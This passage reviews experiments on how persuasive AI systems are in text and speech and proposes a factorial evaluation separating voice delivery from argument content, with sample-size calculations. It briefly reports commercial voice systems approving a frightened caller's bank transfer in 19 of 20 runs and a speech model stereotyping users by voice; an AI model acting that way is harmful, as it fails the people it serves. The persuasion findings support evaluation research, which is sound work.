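None of these policies and studies includes a test of spoken persuasion, and none of the four organisations is known to have run one since OpenAI tested GPT-4o. A newer test may exist, since AI companies publish many safety reports and don't publish everything they test. Synthetic speech has improved since 2024, so GPT-4o's results are a poor substitute for a newer test.

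A small study outside these organisations, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), did include speech. In it, 24 people talked with an AI that replied in a synthetic voice, and they changed their views more than people in control conversations did (*p* = .002). But the control group apparently had only nine people, since the three groups that the AI tried to persuade account for 162 of the 171 participants. The people who heard the voice could also read a transcript during the conversation, so the result does not show how much the voice contributed.

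## Text-only tests of AI persuasion and the cues that text carries

Most experiments on AI persuasion use typed conversations, which have no pitch, accent or apparent age. Their results can still reflect more than argument quality, because text carries other cues. A reply can be long or short, formal or jokey, instant or slow, and the reader may believe that a person or a machine wrote it. Someone who isn't thinking hard can use any of these cues as a shortcut for judging the argument.

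Only some of the cues that text carries are delivery cues in the strict sense. The delay before a reply and the label attached to it can change while the words stay the same. Changing the length, written tone or number of claims requires changing the words, so cues are often harder to separate from content in writing than in speech, where an experimenter can lower the pitch of a recording without altering any words.

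### Experts against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reports experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers later retitled the paper to specify text. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

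| Human persuaders | Attitude change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. It improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The last row comes from a separate analysis, in which the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

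In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser. Afterwards, people rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, such as by giving facts or appealing to emotion. Such uniform ratings may mostly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, as ratings of a "convincing" voice can.

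### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds a message, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so people leaving early does not explain the drop.

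The AI's advantage therefore depended on its long, instant replies. But the limits changed length, speed and content at once, and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. No version of the AI wrote long replies slowly or short ones instantly, so the experiment cannot show whether speed mattered.

Longer replies also leave room for more than claims. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 made more arguments and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It also agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries. It used more long words, which may have made it seem authoritative. Some of these differences are better content and some are closer to cues, and comparing an AI with a human measures both together.

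Replying quickly could make an AI more or less persuasive. Someone who receives 300 words in under a second may be impressed, or may take the speed as proof that no one thought about the answer. Hackenburg's team suggests that long, rapid messages might give people less chance to evaluate and rebut claims. Very fast speech had a similar effect in the experiments on human voices. But readers set their own pace, so in writing the effect would have to come from the amount of text or from a feeling that they should answer soon.

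### Claims as content and as a cue

Hackenburg's team thinks the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. The researchers used software to count the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. Across 13 groups of conversations, which differed in who or what was doing the persuading, the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average attitude change (*R*² = 0.89). On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

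The 89 per cent figure describes 13 averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals, so it does not measure how well the number of claims explains why one person changes her mind and another doesn't. The researchers also did not randomise the number of claims independently. Groups that made more claims tended to write more too, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same model.

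One comparison is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Yet cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12, proportionally similar to the drop from 12 to 4.6, had reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, the coached debaters should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the slowed AI. Either the debaters had some other strength, or the limits hurt the AI in some way besides reducing its claims.

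Even if more claims do persuade more people, it isn't clear why. Each claim may add a little to the case. Alternatively, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one claim that a particular reader finds convincing. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being that one. With *n* claims,

chance of at least one convincing claim = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 46 per cent for 12 claims and 85 per cent for 37. Or readers may weigh none of the claims and conclude that a case with so many facts must be strong. Chaiken's 1980 experiments, which varied the number of arguments, raised the same problem.

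Hackenburg's team says that its data cannot distinguish these explanations. They lead to different predictions only when some of the claims are weak. Adding weak claims should make a case more persuasive to readers who respond to the number of claims, but less persuasive to readers who judge their quality. These experiments never added weak claims on purpose, because every message was meant to persuade.

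Participants rarely noticed false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Argument quality is about how convincing a reason is, not whether it is true. A false statistic can convince a careful reader who has no reason to doubt it, so these results don't prove that participants read carelessly.

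Confident wording, the nearest thing in text to a confident voice, doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI hedged less than the humans, but it also used fewer words that intensify a claim. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closer to randomising the number of claims. They had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from psychology and campaigning did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies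 on listening and personal stories.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The instructions were assigned at random, so they caused the differences in persuasion. But an AI told to use evidence probably also changes its style and structure, so the extra claims may not explain all of the differences.

### Did facts persuade voters by the central route?

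*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on its use of facts. Voters exchanged a few rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a candidate in a national election. The AI moved them by about 3 points out of 100 in the United States and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. When the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada. Science in Poland reports that it fell by 78 per cent in Poland, which leaves about 2 points. Removing personalisation had no significant effect.

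A summary of the paper attributes the persuasion mainly to the central route, meaning relevant facts and evidence. The experiment is good evidence that facts made the AI more persuasive, but weaker evidence for the central route, because the ELM defines a route by how people process a message, not by what it contains. A voter who reads five statistics about health spending may think through each of them, or just decide that the AI knows its subject.

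Removing the facts may also have changed how voters saw the AI. If a voter asks for evidence and the AI has none, it may seem evasive or ignorant, and even an inattentive reader could trust it less as a result. To show that voters were weighing the facts, the experiment would have needed to vary the quality of the facts or how much reason voters had to pay attention.

Other results are consistent with participants having thought carefully, but do not prove that they did. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about the candidates' personalities, and about a third of the effect in the United States remained 41 days later. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more vigilant than a voter who comes across a chatbot by accident.

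Lin's results also show why researchers should be careful with correlations from transcripts. Personalisation was among the strongest predictors of persuasion in the conversations, but removing it made no significant difference. The link between claims and persuasion in Hackenburg's data could be misleading in the same way, although the experiments on prompts and on removing facts make it more believable.

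Vargiu and Nai (2025) observe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both teams' 2025 papers, that people were most persuadable when the AI was polite and used evidence. Of these two factors, the researchers deliberately varied only evidence. Lin's AI was instructed to stay respectful, and politeness was among its most common strategies, so we can't tell from the study how much worse a rude AI with the same facts would have done.

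### Five to ten months later

According to the ELM, attitudes based on careful thought last longer, so how quickly an effect fades is a clue to how people formed the attitude. If the AI's long, rapid messages had persuaded people without their thinking carefully, its effects should have faded faster than those of the slower human persuaders.

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team asked earlier participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept about 14 per cent of its effect and the humans about 5 per cent, whereas shallow processing of the AI's messages would be expected to leave it with the smaller share.

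These percentages are imprecise. The humans' remaining effect could plausibly have been between zero and 1.9 points, or up to 26 per cent of the original. The follow-up therefore does not show that the AI's effects lasted better, but it does show that they can't have faded much faster. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.5 to 2.4. If it had kept half as large a share as the humans, it would have been slightly behind them, because half of its original 12.9 points is less than their 7.3.

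This is only an indirect test of the ELM, because the experiments compared AI with humans rather than people who thought a lot with people who thought a little. The result counts against the theory only if the AI's readers thought less. If they considered its claims about as carefully as a debater's, the ELM predicts similar fading, which is consistent with the data. People may also have remembered more of what the AI told them because it told them more.

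The large overall decline also does not show how people were persuaded, because months of news and conversation can weaken even a carefully reached attitude. Much of the decline may also happen early. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Conversation as a way to make people think

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to directly change elaboration, or how much people think about a message. In two experiments with about 1,800 people each, GPT-4 tried to change participants' minds about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a single message, either general or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, or a motivational interview in which it asked questions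 to help them find their own reasons to change.

The general message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all worked about equally well. Their effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers had expected conversation to persuade people more by making them think more about the issue, and had predicted that the motivational interview would do best and the general message worst.

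Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision, but warn against reading too much into short conversations. Their results are less of a problem for the ELM than they suggest, because the theory makes a prediction about the gap between strong and weak arguments, and these experiments tried to keep argument quality the same. People who think harder about a message that contradicts their politics may also come up with more objections, which could cancel out any gain in persuasion.

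The weak result for motivational interviewing also fits the theory. In those conversations, GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments and worked with people's own thoughts about immigration. Encouraging people to think about the subject without giving them strong new reasons should do little to change their minds.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which seems to contradict Argyle's results. The extra persuasion may have come from extra content rather than from the conversation itself. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so they probably contained far more text and more claims than the message, while Argyle's conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

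To check whether the content stayed the same across the four approaches, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence. They found that the summaries were similar. This check is useful, but a one-sentence summary doesn't show how many facts were used to support the argument.

### Tone in writing

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested written tone more directly. They asked 338 people how far they agreed with proposals such as compulsory school uniforms. Participants answered first with no help, again after reading a supportive opinion written by an AI in a neutral tone, and finally after reading the same opinion in a formal, authoritative, casual or humorous tone. A comparison group read the neutral version twice, to control for the effect of being asked again.

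Tone significantly affected agreement (*p* = .002), mainly because the humorous version differed in its effect from the neutral, formal and authoritative ones. The authoritative and neutral versions did not differ significantly. But with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, and the confident voices in earlier sections usually had smaller effects.

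Participants also disagreed about what a tone meant. One person thought the authoritative version sounded knowledgeable, and another found it arrogant. Listeners agree fairly well on which voices sound confident, but a confident style can persuade some readers and annoy others. The average effect can then be small.

In two further experiments, tone had no significant overall effect on how much people wanted to see a film or on how likely they thought a defendant was to reoffend. However, its effect on interest in the film differed by age. Older participants became keener after a formal advertisement and less keen after a romantic one, so tone may need to suit the reader, as a voice may need to suit the listener.

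Okoso and colleagues tried to change only the tone, but their examples show how difficult that is. In the neutral version of one opinion, cancelling student debt "can reduce" graduates' stress. In the authoritative version, it "will decisively reduce" it, which is a stronger claim as well as a more confident tone. A speaker can say "can reduce" firmly or hesitantly, but a writer who wants to sound surer usually has to claim more.

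### Believing that the partner is an AI

The label on a message is easier to isolate because researchers can change it without changing the text. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

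Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed. People see little point in arguing with it, so they raise fewer objections and become more open to the other side. In ELM terms, they could be thinking less about the arguments or thinking about them more favourably. If they think less, believing that their partner is an AI should help weak arguments most and could hurt strong ones. People's replies also influence what the AI writes next, so those who argue less may read different arguments.

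Reason reports that in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of online debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards that opponent's position. The researchers suggest that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But the study did not randomly assign what people believed about their opponent, and good arguments may have led some of them to think it was an AI. Stanford University (2025) reports that people were more receptive to opposing views when researchers attributed those views to an AI, although this does not show that they changed their minds.

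Labels on one-way messages seem to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people 1.0 point less than those labelled as human-written (95 per cent interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). Almost everyone believed the labels. This result is compatible with Tomaino's explanation, because someone reading a single message cannot argue back and expect an answer.

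An AI's persuasiveness can depend more on what people believe about that particular AI than on whether they know it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some first read warnings that its training favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning reduced belief change by 28 per cent, from 1.20 to 0.86 on a five-point scale.

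To find out why, DiGiuseppe and Robison then examined what people had typed. People who were warned wrote more and argued more. This looks more like biased processing than the effect of a simple cue, which might have led people to dismiss ChatGPT and make less effort. More arguing went with less persuasion, the mirror image of Tomaino's result.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. Labelling the speaker as an AI or a human seems to change how much the arguments persuade people, but not to substitute for the arguments.

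In the experiment that slowed the AI down, participants rated the slower, terser version as 7.5 points more human-like than the unlimited one. If people argue back more with a partner who seems human, part of the 4.2 points that the AI lost may have come from that impression rather than from the AI making fewer claims.

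## Designing an evaluation that varies delivery and content separately

Hackenburg's team changed length, speed and content at once in the experiment that slowed down its AI. A factorial experiment can separate these effects by randomising delivery, argument quality and elaboration independently, as Smith and Shaffer did for human speech in 1995. No experiment covered so far has done this with an AI voice.

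### The groups

Suppose a company wants to know how persuasive its voice assistant is about pensions. The assistant's language model writes the best case it can for raising the retirement age, and the researchers build a weak version from arguments that a pretest group found unconvincing. Both versions should support the reform and have the same length and number of arguments. A speech synthesiser then reads each version in a plain voice and in a confident one.

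Half the listeners sit somewhere quiet and expect to explain their answers afterwards. The other half remember a ten-digit number while they listen, as in the wireless charger experiment. Two voices, two versions and two levels of elaboration make eight groups. Four more groups read a transcript of the strong or weak version, with or without the distraction. A difference between readers and listeners could come from the voice or the pace. Showing the text line by line at the speed of speech would hold the pace constant, but few people read that way.

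A control group hears a message of the same length on an unrelated subject. The company can compare its two voices without this group, but it needs the group to judge how large the difference is relative to the message's overall effect. A 2-point gap between voices is minor if the message moves people by 12 points, but it is most of the effect if the message moves them by 3.

Participants state their position before and after the message, so they may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on spoken conversations, reduced this risk by placing the target question among questions about social media and climate change. Its control group recorded a short statement of their own views on the topic. This is a better control for a conversation because some people change their minds just from putting an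 opinion into words.

Leaving out a combination of voice and text limits what an experiment can measure. In the listening experiment in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026), six voices advertised as flirtatious or seductive read both a sexualised text and a neutral passage, but four informative voices read only the neutral passage. Comparing the neutral readings isolates the effect of the voice, and comparing the two texts within the six voices isolates the effect of the words. Because no informative voice read a sexualised text, the researchers could not estimate how the effect of the words depends on the voice.

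### The regression

Researchers can analyse the eight spoken groups with one regression. In this regression, *D* is ½ for the confident voice and −½ for the plain one, *Q* is ½ for strong arguments and −½ for weak ones, and *E* is ½ for attentive listeners and −½ for distracted ones. *B* is the listener's answer before the message.

attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*Q* + *b*₃*E* + *b*₄*DQ* + *b*₅*DE* + *b*₆*QE* + *b*₇*DQE* + *cB* + error

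| Coefficient | Question |
|---|---|
| *b*₁ | Does the confident voice persuade more on average? |
| *b*₂ | Do strong arguments persuade more than weak ones? |
| *b*₃ | Do attentive listeners end up agreeing more than distracted ones? |
| *b*₄ | Does the confident voice help strong arguments more than weak ones? |
| *b*₅ | Does the voice have a larger effect on attentive listeners than on distracted ones? |
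| *b*₆ | Does argument quality matter more to attentive listeners? |
| *b*₇ | Does the answer to *b*₄ depend on how attentive listeners are? |

In the notation used earlier, *b*₁ is *V* and *b*₄ is *I*, each averaged over the two levels of elaboration. The researcher should check *b*₆ before interpreting *b*₅ or *b*₇. If argument quality affects the attentive group no more than the distracted one, the attempt to change elaboration probably failed.

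The sign of *b*₅ helps distinguish a simple cue from a bias. In the invented scores from the table of ELM patterns, *b*₅ is −10 when the voice is a simple cue and +8 when it biases thinking. The average effect of the voice, *b*₁, is 5 and 4 respectively, so it would barely distinguish the two cases. Testing whether the voice changes how much people think would require a third, moderate level of elaboration.

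If a researcher codes each factor as 0 or 1, the voice coefficient, *b*₁, is the effect of the confident voice on distracted people who hear weak arguments. Someone who reads it as the average effect could draw the wrong conclusion even if the analysis is correct.

### How many people

Suppose attitudes run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation (SD) of 25. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level,

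total sample = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

Detecting a 2-point average effect of the voice therefore requires about 4,900 people. Detecting a 2-point difference between two effects, such as the voice's effect with strong arguments and with weak ones, requires about 19,600. Each effect is estimated from half the sample, and the errors in both add up, so the standard error doubles. Halving it takes four times as many people.

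Interactions are also often smaller than the main effects. The figure in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect, but the relative size depends on the pattern of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions by whether one effect reverses, removes or only weakens the other, and the table applies this classification to a confident voice.

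| What the researcher wants to detect | Sample without a baseline answer | Sample with a baseline answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voice adds 2 points on average | 4,900 | 1,760 |
| Voice adds 2 points to strong arguments and takes 2 from weak ones | 4,900 | 1,760 |
| Voice adds 2 points to strong arguments and nothing to weak ones | 19,600 | 7,060 |
| Voice adds 2 points to strong arguments and 1 to weak ones | 78,400 | 28,200 |

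The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after the message. Earlier answers then account for 64 per cent of the variance in later ones (0.8²). Adjusting for them leaves 36 per cent of the variance, so the experiment needs 36 per cent of the sample it would need without the adjustment. With a correlation of 0.6, it would need 64 per cent.

If 7,060 people fill the eight spoken groups, each group has about 880. Adding four transcript groups and a control group of the same size brings the total to about 11,500. The same listeners contribute to every coefficient, so the experiment would also have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average voice effect of 1 point. The three-way interaction, *b*₇, would have to be around 4 points to have the same chance of being detected.

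A 2-point effect of voice is a reasonable target for the evaluation to detect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British political issues, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to its effect, while personalising its arguments added 0.4. A voice that added 2 points would matter about as much as the best prompt they tested.

### Why the experiment needs many voices

These figures treat listeners as the only source of chance variation, but voices vary too.

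Roche and colleagues had students listen to someone answer a trivia question such as "Is a leopard a cat?" with "yeah" or "no" and rate from 0 to 100 how confident the answer sounded. Some students heard one woman and a copy of her voice lowered to a male pitch. Others heard four women and four lowered copies. With one woman, a "no" with rising intonation sounded less confident in her own voice than in the lowered copy, by roughly 20 points according to the paper's coefficients. With four women, the difference disappeared (*p* = .95 when the voices were mixed together).

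A researcher with only the first result would have concluded that rising intonation makes women sound less confident than men. But that woman's recording may have been unusual. The larger set included the same pair of voices, but a 20-point gap in one of four pairs would average about 5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Roche and colleagues prefer another explanation, that students who heard many men and women use rising intonation stopped treating it as a feminine habit. Those students also rated four times as many clips, so practice or boredom may have affected their ratings.

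The two explanations lead to different recommendations. If the first voice was unusual, researchers should use more voices. If hearing many voices weakens a stereotype, playing many voices to each participant could hide an effect on real users, who mostly hear one. Researchers can address both problems by using many voices but playing only one to each participant. The study measured how confident the voices sounded, so it does not show whether the stereotype would have affected persuasion.

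The number of voices also limits precision. Suppose the persuasiveness of voices of the same gender has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and 1,760 people who gave baseline answers take part. The table shows the chance of detecting a true 2-point difference between male and female voices, assuming the researcher knows how much voices vary.

| Voices of each gender | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 2-point difference |
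|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.07 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 72% |

Recruiting more listeners cannot make up for having too few voices. With five voices of each gender, the chance of detecting an effect would be only about 72 per cent even with an unlimited number of listeners. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional sample-size calculations are unreliable here because they ignore variation between stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should choose stimuli by the same criteria they use to choose participants.

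Commercial systems may not offer enough voices. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how AI systems disclose their identity, lists ten preset voices for GPT-4o's audio model. One researcher labelled three as male and six as female, and removed the tenth. That split gives about the same precision for comparing male and female voices as four of each.

Testing tone requires fewer voices than testing gender, because the same synthetic speaker can read the script in both a plain and a confident tone. Comparing the two readings cancels out any general advantage of that speaker, leaving speakers to differ only in how well their confident tone works.

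### Checking what listeners hear

Speech synthesisers do not always produce the voice they are instructed to produce. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, had people judge speech from five synthesisers. When OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts was instructed to sound elderly, 163 of 180 ratings described the speaker as an adult under 65 and 5 as elderly. The same synthesiser followed instructions about loudness, pitch, speed and the strength of an emotion fairly reliably. An experiment on tone could therefore use instructions, while one on age would do better to choose voices that already sound old or young.

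A separate group of listeners should judge each voice's age, gender and tone before the main experiment. Their options should include "unclear", so they don't have to choose between two ages when neither fits. They should also rate how confident each voice sounds, so the researchers can match male and female voices. Participants in the main experiment are a poor source for these ratings, as the 1981 experiment showed.

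Changing a voice's style can also change its speed. In *Do AI voices follow social nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues had 22 synthetic voices read the same 105-word script with instructions to sound either polite and formal or casual and informal. All 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices were significantly slower when polite. Based on the paper's average speeds, the polite readings took about 26 per cent longer for Google's voices and 8 per cent longer for OpenAI's.

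One Google voice spoke for about 48 seconds when polite and 33 when casual, or roughly 130 and 190 words a minute. Speed differences of that size changed the effect of argument quality in the first experiment by Guyer and colleagues. To isolate the effect of politeness, researchers would have to edit the recordings to the same length. They can leave the speed alone if they want to know what happens when a company tells its assistant to be polite.

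Even with a fixed script, the synthesiser may add, drop or slur words. Researchers can check by transcribing each recording automatically and flagging those with too many errors. *MINT-Bench* (2026), a test of speech synthesisers, rejects recordings this way, with a different threshold for each language. *Poly-InstructTTS* (2026) suggests that training a synthesiser on extreme emotions weakens the match between its speech and the text. But *FlexiVoice* (2026) points out that speech recognisers also do worse on emotional speech, so some of the apparent errors will be the recogniser's. A person should therefore listen to the flagged recordings before any are rejected, because rejecting them all automatically may remove the most expressive ones and leave researchers comparing a neutral voice with a slightly less neutral one.

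### Same words or same prompt

Researchers can hold the words constant by using recordings. In a live call, they can hold only the AI's instructions constant, and what the AI says depends partly on the listener.

In an experiment with live calls, Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned 616 British adults to a control group or to a spoken conversation with GPT-4o that lasted about ten minutes on average. The question was whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The prompt assigned the model one of these positions or none, and did not tell it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards the model's assigned position, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. They also moved in a pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned position. Researchers could study delivery by keeping the position the same and randomising the voice.

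As in the sales calls, this would measure the voice's total effect, including any changes in what listeners say and how the AI replies. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes a man who laughed six times while talking to an apologetic assistant with a feminine voice and once while talking to one with a masculine voice. He is only one person, but reactions like his could change what an AI says next.

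To isolate the effect of the voice, researchers can take transcripts of live calls, have a synthesiser read the AI's side in each voice, and play the results to new listeners. This is better than adjusting for the AI's words after the calls, because people who draw long, detailed replies from an AI differ from people who don't. The figures below are invented examples of how much the new listeners' attitudes changed.

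| Source of the AI's words | Played in voice A | Played in voice B |
|---|---|---|
| Live calls in voice A | 8 | 6 |
| Live calls in voice B | 7 | 5 |

The voices differ by 3 points in total (8 − 5), of which 2 come from Voice A's sound and 1 from the words it led to. But the new listeners would only be overhearing these conversations.

### When the AI's own words change

A style instruction can also change the AI's words. Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, told speech models to keep to one style throughout a conversation. When told to speak fast, Google's Gemini Live also used fewer words in its first reply, while GPT-4o used at least as many and sped up. Someone comparing fast and slow versions of Gemini Live would therefore be comparing shorter and longer arguments too.

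The models also followed style instructions less consistently as the conversation went on. GPT-4o mini followed an instruction to sound sad 65 percentage points less often in its next three replies than in its first. Several models did even worse when the instruction was in the system message, where a company would normally put it. A system that combined a separate language model and synthesiser, and repeated the instruction at every turn, kept its emotional tone almost unchanged. This setup is safer for live experiments, and the model that writes the words doesn't receive the style instruction.

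These were 2024 and 2025 models, but newer ones can have similar problems. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, and none scored above 14.7 out of 100 for expressing the right emotion aloud.

Speech models that process audio directly may also respond to the user's voice. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played eight models recordings of men and women saying the same words, then asked which of two terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", better described the speaker. For occupations, a man's voice multiplied the odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick the stereotypically male term by about 1.9. Three models showed no significant bias. Wang and colleagues played one model the same user lines in happy, sad and angry voices, and its scores for conversation, staying in role and safety varied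 by 4 to 6 points.

Other systems seem to ignore the user's tone. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems in simulated calls. When a frightened caller authorised a bank transfer, the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs, although three of the four, when asked directly, could usually tell that the caller sounded frightened. The study measured the systems' decisions, so the caller's tone may still have changed their wording. With a firmer prompt, the systems referred 15 of 20 frightened callers to other staff.

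Developers have some incentive to make models adapt their replies to the user's voice. The benchmark *ParaS2S* (2025) gives its highest score to replies that suit the user's apparent age, gender or mood. Before a live experiment, researchers should therefore play the same user lines to the AI in several voices and compare its replies. They need several runs per voice, because models often answer the same question differently even when the voice is the same.

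### Is separate variation worth it?

A factorial experiment is useful mainly because it shows whether to change an assistant's arguments or its voice. A new voice will not fix an assistant that persuades people through misleading claims, and retraining the model to argue more fairly will leave most of its effect in place if that effect comes from a very confident tone.

Varying delivery and content separately also makes comparisons between models fairer. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive in writing than the August 2024 version. If the older version had spoken in a voice that added 2 points, the gap would have appeared to be only 1.5. Testing both versions in the same set of voices avoids this. For models that produce their own speech, researchers can also have the same synthesiser read all the transcripts.

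Another reason is that a persuader can choose the best voice, while an evaluation usually tests an arbitrary one. If voices differ by the standard deviation of 1.25 points assumed above, the best of 20 will on average be about 2.3 points more persuasive than a typical one. A test with 100 listeners per voice and baseline answers may miss the best voice, however. The top-scoring voice would appear about 3.6 points better than average but would really be only about 1.5 points better. As with matched voices, retesting that voice on new listeners would correct the estimate.

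The factorial design includes an assistant that gives weak arguments in a confident voice, which nobody will buy. A company that only wants to know how persuasive its finished product is can skip that version, since people always hear the product's words and voice together. Its test would also be more precise, because the factorial design puts only one listener in eight in the group that hears strong arguments in a confident voice and has reason to pay attention. But the result would apply only to that combination of model and voice, so the company would have to test again whenever it changed either.

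A harder objection is that delivery can change meaning. In "The reform won't cut *your* pension", stress on "your" suggests that it will cut someone else's. A confident voice that stresses different words may therefore change the argument, even if the script stays the same. Speech synthesisers are little help, since the best of the five that Lin, Chou and colleagues tested stressed the requested word only 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent by chance. Researchers can ask a few listeners to write down the claims they hear in each recording, and re-record any passage that people understand differently in the two voices. They should also pretest the strong and weak arguments aloud in both voices. These checks won't remove every difference in meaning, so some of the voice effect estimated by the regression may come from content.

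The complete design needs about 11,500 people, so cost is a reasonable concern for a university team, though less so for a large AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 for their 2025 experiments. Smaller teams could drop the weak arguments or the distraction, but then they could not explain how the voice works. Dropping the extra voices would be a mistake, because they cost almost nothing to synthesise.

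Average voice effects may also be too small to matter. The experiment with political phone calls found no meaningful overall difference between male and female voices, and if most voice effects are similarly small, researchers will learn more by spending their money on studying arguments. But gender is only one cue, and the experiment could not rule out a difference of around 1 point in 100. An average can also hide gains from matching voices to listeners. The best compromise is to run the full experiment when speech technology or the way companies use it changes substantially, and to use cheaper tests for each new model in between.

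### When a text test is enough

A text test is enough for a product that only produces text. It can also compare the arguments of two models that will use the same voices, provided that an earlier factorial experiment found little interaction between voice and argument quality. If a model's writing is already too persuasive to meet a company's safety limit, a voice test is unnecessary.

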